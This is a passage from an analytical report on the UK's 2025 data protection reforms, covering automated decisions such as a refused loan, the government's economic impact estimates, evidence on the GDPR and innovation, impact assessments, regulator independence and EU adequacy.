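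This standard would partly address ORG's concern about automation bias. A reviewer who confirms whatever the software recommends does not meet it, so the decision counts as solely automated and the safeguards apply. But an outsider will still find it hard to tell whether a reviewer agreed after careful thought or out of habit. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The draft recommends that they record what the reviewer did, which would at least give an investigator something to examine.

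The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the Commission still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). It must also write a statutory code of practice on the subject under regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (2026), a note by the law firm Burges Salmon.

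### A refused loan under each set of rules

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of £5,000. The bank's software assesses her income and repayment history and refuses her within seconds, because her credit file wrongly shows an unpaid debt. The bank uses no sensitive data.

Under the old article, the bank needed an exception. It would probably have argued that automation was necessary for entering into the loan contract, or asked for her explicit consent. Under the new articles, it needs only a lawful basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests with the balancing test. In both cases, she can ask for a human to intervene and contest the refusal. Her chance to give her side matters as much as the review, because an employee who reads the same faulty file will probably refuse her again.

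The rules give different results if an employee takes part:

| How the bank refuses her | Old Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D | ORG's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | Bank needs an exception; she can get a review | Bank needs no exception; she can get a review | Bank needs an exception; she can get a review |
| Employee confirms the refusal without reading the file | Same as above, on the ICO's reading | Same as above, by the Act's definition | Same as above |
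| Employee reads the file and can overrule the software, but usually follows it | Article does not apply | Safeguards do not apply if the involvement is meaningful | She can probably get a review |

The new law changes little for this applicant, because the bank could often use an exception under the old law. The effect is greater where an organisation has neither a contract with the person nor their consent. ORG's proposal would have helped her most in the last case, where she would otherwise depend on an employee being willing to disagree with the software.

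### Delli Santi's criticism of the new articles

Delli Santi opposed the change in his 2024 briefing to the Lords and his 2025 evidence to the Commons. He objected mainly that the bill lifted the general restriction and kept it only for sensitive data. People would then have to discover and challenge bad decisions themselves, whereas the old rule required organisations to justify automating a decision.

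He also opposed letting ministers decide what counts as meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to stop companies from relying on token reviewers, but they could also declare a weak form of review sufficient, and everyone subject to it would lose the safeguards. Parliament would be unlikely to block such a decision because, as delli Santi said about recognised legitimate interests, it almost never rejects a statutory instrument.

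The government answered that the safeguards remain and that organisations can now automate useful decisions that the old article blocked. It had promised "scope for innovation with appropriate safeguards in place". Another argument for its position is that a company legally allowed to automate a decision has less reason to add a token employee and pretend that a person made it. But the company still has some reason to do so, since meaningful human involvement would free it from the safeguards altogether.

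The Dutch authority fined Uber partly for breaking a prohibition that the UK has now lifted for most data. If Uber's software suspended a driver in London today, the suspension could be lawful if Uber had a lawful basis, informed him and gave him access to a human reviewer. He might still be without work while he waited for the review. If he won, he would get his account back, but Article 22C gives him no right to the lost earnings.

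The safeguards also help only if organisations apply them. The ICO found that many employers probably relied on solely automated decisions in recruitment with too few safeguards, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A job applicant who receives a standard rejection email has no reason to ask for human review unless the employer discloses that software made the decision.

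## Would looser data protection rules have spurred innovation?

The government's main reason for changing the law was economic: it expected looser, clearer rules to lead organisations to use more data and become more productive as a result. It used this argument to justify the vague "business innovation" purpose and the new rules on automated decisions.

### The government's estimates

The UK Government published an economic analysis with the consultation in 2021. It estimated that the reform would bring a net benefit of £1.45 billion over ten years if the UK kept its EU adequacy decision. If the UK lost the decision, the estimate fell to £1.04 billion, because organisations would have to spend £410 million on other legal arrangements for receiving data from the EU. Ministers said they did not expect to lose the decision. Neither estimate included effects on trade. When an MP asked about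 these effects, DCMS replied that it was still seeking the information to calculate them, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

Most of the benefit was a forecast gain in productivity. DCMS attributed £1.11 billion to its measures on innovation, but the savings it listed for them on legal advice and other compliance work came to only about £19 million a year. The rest was extra output from firms using more data. The analysts based this forecast mainly on a study in which firms that made much heavier use of online data were 8 per cent more productive. The study found an association, which may exist because well-run firms are better at using data and at everything else. Their figures for the cost of compliance came mainly from official estimates made in 2012, six years before the GDPR took effect. The largest saving the analysts listed, almost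 £55 million a year, came from limits on subject access requests that the 2025 Act mostly leaves out.

The official estimate for the 2025 Act is about ten times as large. In the impact assessment, DSIT's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put the net benefit at £10.6 billion over ten years, within a range of £3.2 billion to £20.1 billion. But the Act covers much more than data protection:

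| Part of the 2025 Act | Net benefit over ten years (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Digital map of underground pipes and cables | 4,608 |
| Digital identity services | 4,253 |
| Data protection and privacy | 1,222 |
| Policing, security and registers of births and deaths | 398 |
| IT standards in health and social care | 138 |
| Reform of the ICO | -14 |

Data protection and privacy account for less than an eighth of the total. The largest benefit comes from helping builders avoid buried pipes and cables, which they hit about 60,000 times a year. The total leaves out smart data schemes, which let customers pass their data from one company to another, as Open Banking does for bank accounts. DSIT could not value these schemes until ministers had written the detailed rules. A separate UK government study, *Potential economic impact of future smart data use cases*, estimated that five uses of smart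 data could bring £26.3 billion between 2028 and 2043.

DSIT expected the data protection changes to have a small effect on innovation. It estimated that they would lead about 1,000 businesses to use more data, and that this would raise output by £36 million a year in an economy that produces more than £2 trillion. Using a survey of businesses, it estimated that fewer than 5,000 of the firms that analyse data found the law unclear and had failed to introduce a new or improved product for that reason. It then assumed that a quarter of the relevant firms would respond to the changes on legitimate interests, 35 per cent to those on research and 10 per cent to those on AI. It had little evidence for these percentages and tested higher and lower ones, which gave a range of £15 million to £74 million a year.

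DSIT described improving marketing or sales as being on the list of recognised legitimate interests, and used the number of firms that do this to estimate the savings. But the Act limits that list to public interests. The Act does confirm that direct marketing may be an ordinary legitimate interest, which could save some firms from needing legal advice.

The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the government's impact assessments, found the first version of the assessment for the earlier bill not fit for purpose, according to its *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. In October 2024 it gave the new assessment a green rating, but the committee's opinion explains that the rating covers only the direct costs to business and the analysis of small firms, so it does not endorse the £10.6 billion.

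### Did the GDPR hold innovation back?

Open Rights Group complained of an "overall lack of convincing analysis or supporting evidence" behind the government's conclusions. It argued that the UK had become a "science superpower" with a thriving digital sector under the rules that ministers now called an obstacle, and it quoted DCMS's remark that the country ranked second in the world for science and research. This shows that a country can succeed under strict rules, but it does not rule out that the rules held innovation back, because British science was strong long before 2018 and might have done better under different rules.

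Economists have found signs that the GDPR reduced venture capital investment in EU technology companies. In a 2018 study that the UK Government cited, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to American companies, technology companies in the EU made 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week and raised 39.6 per cent less in an average deal. The comparison helps to rule out a worldwide fall in investment as the cause. But the data ended a few months after the GDPR took effect, so the study could not show whether investors stayed away or only waited to see how regulators would apply the law.

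Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel covered a longer period in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), following 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared because of the GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half. They estimated that this would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third, but did not put a value on the privacy that users gained. Some of the lost apps may have made money in ways the law was meant to stop, but the fall in new apps is too large to fit ORG's account that the rules only helped innovation.

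These studies measured the effects of introducing the whole GDPR, while DCMS proposed to change parts of it. A developer who gave up on an app because of the GDPR as a whole would not necessarily return because the UK had shortened the assessment for legitimate interests. Many developers would still have to follow the EU's rules to offer their apps there. The evidence supports the government's claim that data protection can hold back innovation, but gives little indication of how much the proposed changes would have helped.

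DSIT also cited research on German start-ups that partly supports each side. The GDPR sometimes stimulated innovation, but privacy rules as a whole made it harder for start-ups to get data, especially for AI. The researchers thought firms might also abandon ideas they wrongly believed were illegal. Those firms mainly need better advice, which ORG proposed, while changing the law would help firms that need data they cannot lawfully use.

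### Trust and guidance

Open Rights Group (ORG) did not accept that data protection and innovation were opposites, arguing that people share data when they can predict what will happen to it and have a remedy if something goes wrong. Its example was the government's plan to extend the idea of Open Banking to energy and telephone companies, so that customers could find better deals and new firms could compete. ORG thought such schemes would "look entirely untrustworthy" without firm and enforceable data protection. A customer who fears that a price comparison service will resell her energy records has a good reason not to connect her account.

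Some evidence supports this argument. The ODI, an institute that promotes data sharing, lists a 2021 study by the consultancy Frontier Economics which found that greater trust consistently leads to more sharing. Frontier Economics estimated that a 25 per cent increase in trust could be worth 0.7 to 2 per cent of GDP. But that would be a very large increase in trust, which also depends on data breaches, news stories and people's own experience of a company. In a government survey that DSIT cited, 64 per cent of people were comfortable with uses of data they could easily understand, but only 44 per cent were comfortable with private companies using data to grow the economy and create jobs.

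DSIT accepted that a loss of trust could make people less willing to share data and so reduce the benefits of the 2025 Act, but it did not quantify this risk. The risk matters most for digital identity and smart data, which depend on people choosing to take part. The map of pipes and cables does not depend on trust in the same way, because it contains hardly any information about people.

Instead of new law, ORG wanted clearer guidance and stronger enforcement from the ICO. It thought that guidance, unlike legislation, could take a researcher or small business through a decision step by step. About 40 per cent of businesses told DCMS in 2020 that they were unsure of key definitions. By 2024 only 13 per cent disagreed that the ICO's guidance was clear, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the figures do not measure an improvement.

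New legislation also creates uncertainty. The UK Government expected organisations to spend £239 million learning the rules it proposed in 2021, and DSIT later listed about 20 areas in which the ICO would have to write new guidance or heavily revise existing guidance. But guidance cannot remove a real restriction, and a court may disagree with it, so a cautious company may prefer a clear sentence in an Act. ORG's remedy combines guidance with enforcement. Enforcement helps honest firms by stopping competitors from gaining an advantage by breaking the law, but it may also make honest firms more cautious.

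### Research as a test case

This argument about guidance worked for some of the research proposals but not for others. DCMS said the rules on research were spread across several laws and that some rules slowed or stopped research. It proposed bringing them together in one place, in addition to the statutory definition and the separate lawful basis.

Ministers dropped the separate lawful basis for research after most respondents told the UK Government that they didn't see the existing ones as a barrier. A new basis would have left the people studied worse off and done little to help researchers.

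Most respondents wanted a definition of scientific research in the law because they thought it would give researchers more certainty. Open Rights Group replied that the law already had one, in Recital 159. Recitals are part of a law's preamble and help courts interpret it, but they do not bind courts as articles do. ORG objected that moving the definition into the law's articles could make it so broad that companies would present commercial projects as science, or so rigid that it would exclude new kinds of research. Either could happen, but a single definition is unlikely to have both faults to the same degree.

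Ministers based the definition of scientific research on the wording of Recital 159, which about a third of respondents thought suitable and another third thought too vague. As ORG had feared, the 2025 Act covers commercial as well as non-commercial research, though the research must still reasonably be described as scientific. The change is smaller than it looks, because the recital already included privately funded research and technological development.

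ORG also opposed bringing the research rules together and preferred a plain guide. Most respondents disagreed with ORG, but the ICO then published draft guidance with a table of the existing rules. The UK Government cited this guidance when it decided in 2022 to move only some provisions instead of writing a new chapter. By the time of the 2025 Act, DSIT again listed a single chapter among the measures.

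Researchers who collect data directly from people must tell them if they later use it for something else. DCMS proposed an exemption for research where this would take disproportionate effort, such as a study that has followed patients for decades and lost touch with many of them. Most respondents opposed the exemption because people would lose control of their data, but the 2025 Act includes it. It would remove a real obstacle for some long studies that guidance could not have removed, although people who are never told about a new study cannot object to it.

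DSIT expected the research changes to lead few firms to innovate. It estimated that 428 businesses doing research and development had failed to introduce a product because the law was unclear, and assumed that 150 would use more data after the reform. These figures leave out universities and hospitals, where much of the benefit may lie.

### Test and Trace and the impact assessment

ORG's main example of a rule that helps innovation was the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which DCMS proposed to make optional. A DPIA must identify the risks to people and set out how the organisation will reduce them.

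ORG answered with the example of NHS Test and Trace, England's Covid-19 contact tracing programme. The programme started in May 2020 and collected the names, contact details and symptoms of people with the disease, along with details of the people they had met. The government planned to keep patients' records for 20 years. ORG threatened legal action, and in July 2020 the government admitted that it had started the programme without a DPIA covering all of it. It also cut the retention period to 8 years. ORG argued that a proper assessment would have found such problems before the public had to rely on the programme.

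In a DPIA, an organisation has to consider how long it needs to keep data, so officials would at least have had to justify the 20 years. But the case does not prove that they would have chosen a shorter period without outside pressure. The legal duty more clearly helped ORG, which could point to a missing document instead of having to prove that the programme had harmed someone. The government could reply that speed mattered in an epidemic. A long assessment might have delayed the programme, but officials could have had a short one ready at the start and added to it later.

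A DPIA is also fairly cheap by the government's figures. In 2021 the UK Government put the cost at £990 a year for a business that needs one, based on four hours of a lawyer's time and two of a clerk's. This leaves out the time of the staff who design the project, so the true cost is probably higher. The consultation proposed to drop the duty to write DPIAs, but the government's analysts assumed that the duty would remain, so their estimate of the benefits did not support dropping it.

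Many respondents shared ORG's concern, but ministers kept to the plan in 2022. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that some businesses would no longer need to carry out data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) or have a data protection officer. The two failed bills would have replaced the DPIA with a simpler assessment. The 2025 Act left these changes out, so organisations must still write DPIAs and many must still appoint an officer.

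### A regulator with a duty to promote growth

The guidance and enforcement that ORG preferred depend on a regulator willing to act against powerful organisations, including the government. ORG feared that DCMS's plans, which included priorities set by ministers and a duty to consider growth, would make the ICO less independent. The growth duty might make it hesitate to stop a profitable use of data, and ministers' priorities might deter it from investigating a programme like Test and Trace.

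A duty to have regard to something does not require a regulator to put it first, and it is reasonable to ask the ICO to avoid needless costs. The priorities set by ministers were a more serious threat, because the ICO also regulates ministers' own departments. The UK Government reported that respondents to its consultation supported reform of the ICO but stressed that it must stay independent.

The 2025 Act partly meets these concerns. The regulator's principal objective is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust, but it must also have regard to innovation and competition. The Act leaves out the ministerial statement of priorities, although DSIT still listed it among the measures. Despite ORG's opposition, Parliament no longer has to approve changes to the Commissioner's salary. The regulator also gained enforcement powers that ORG could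 welcome, such as compelling witnesses to attend interviews and commissioning technical reports.

People with a complaint should now expect the organisation concerned to deal with it first. DSIT hoped this would free the regulator from many minor cases so that it could concentrate on serious ones. It expected the change to save only £300,000 to £400,000 a year, so most of the benefit would have to come from better investigations.

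### The risk to EU adequacy

Looser rules could most easily have cost more than they brought in if they led the European Commission to withdraw the UK's adequacy decision. Companies in the EU would then have needed other safeguards to send personal data to the UK, usually standard contract clauses, which each company has to put in place and check. ORG warned that the reform put the decision at risk. The government answered that the EU does not require other countries to have identical rules.

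DSIT estimated that losing the adequacy decision would cost businesses a one-off £190 million to £460 million for the contracts, plus £210 million to £420 million a year in lost exports. It left these figures out of the £10.6 billion because it did not know how likely the loss was. It valued the data protection and privacy changes at about £120 million a year. The lost exports are not directly comparable with that figure, because a company that loses an export order also avoids the cost of fulfilling it. Even so, a modest risk of losing adequacy could cancel much of the benefit of the changes.

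The UK has not lost adequacy. The Commission's 2021 decision was due to expire in June 2025. The Commission extended it by six months while Parliament finished the bill, then renewed it in December 2025 until 27 December 2031. The government was therefore right that it could change the law and keep adequacy. But the renewal does not show that the 2021 plan would have passed, because the Commission assessed the 2025 Act, which kept DPIAs and human review and had a much shorter list of legitimate interests than DCMS first proposed. The Commission can also withdraw the renewed decision early.

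### Measuring the effect of the Act

DSIT has promised to review the Act within five years. It will be hard to measure how much innovation the data protection changes caused, because they apply to every organisation in the country and leave no similar group under the old rules for comparison. DSIT plans to use business surveys and a long-term study of data use and productivity instead, but expects that it will be difficult to separate the law's effect from that of other changes. In 2026, before any results were available, the government issued a call for evidence on data regulation and AI.
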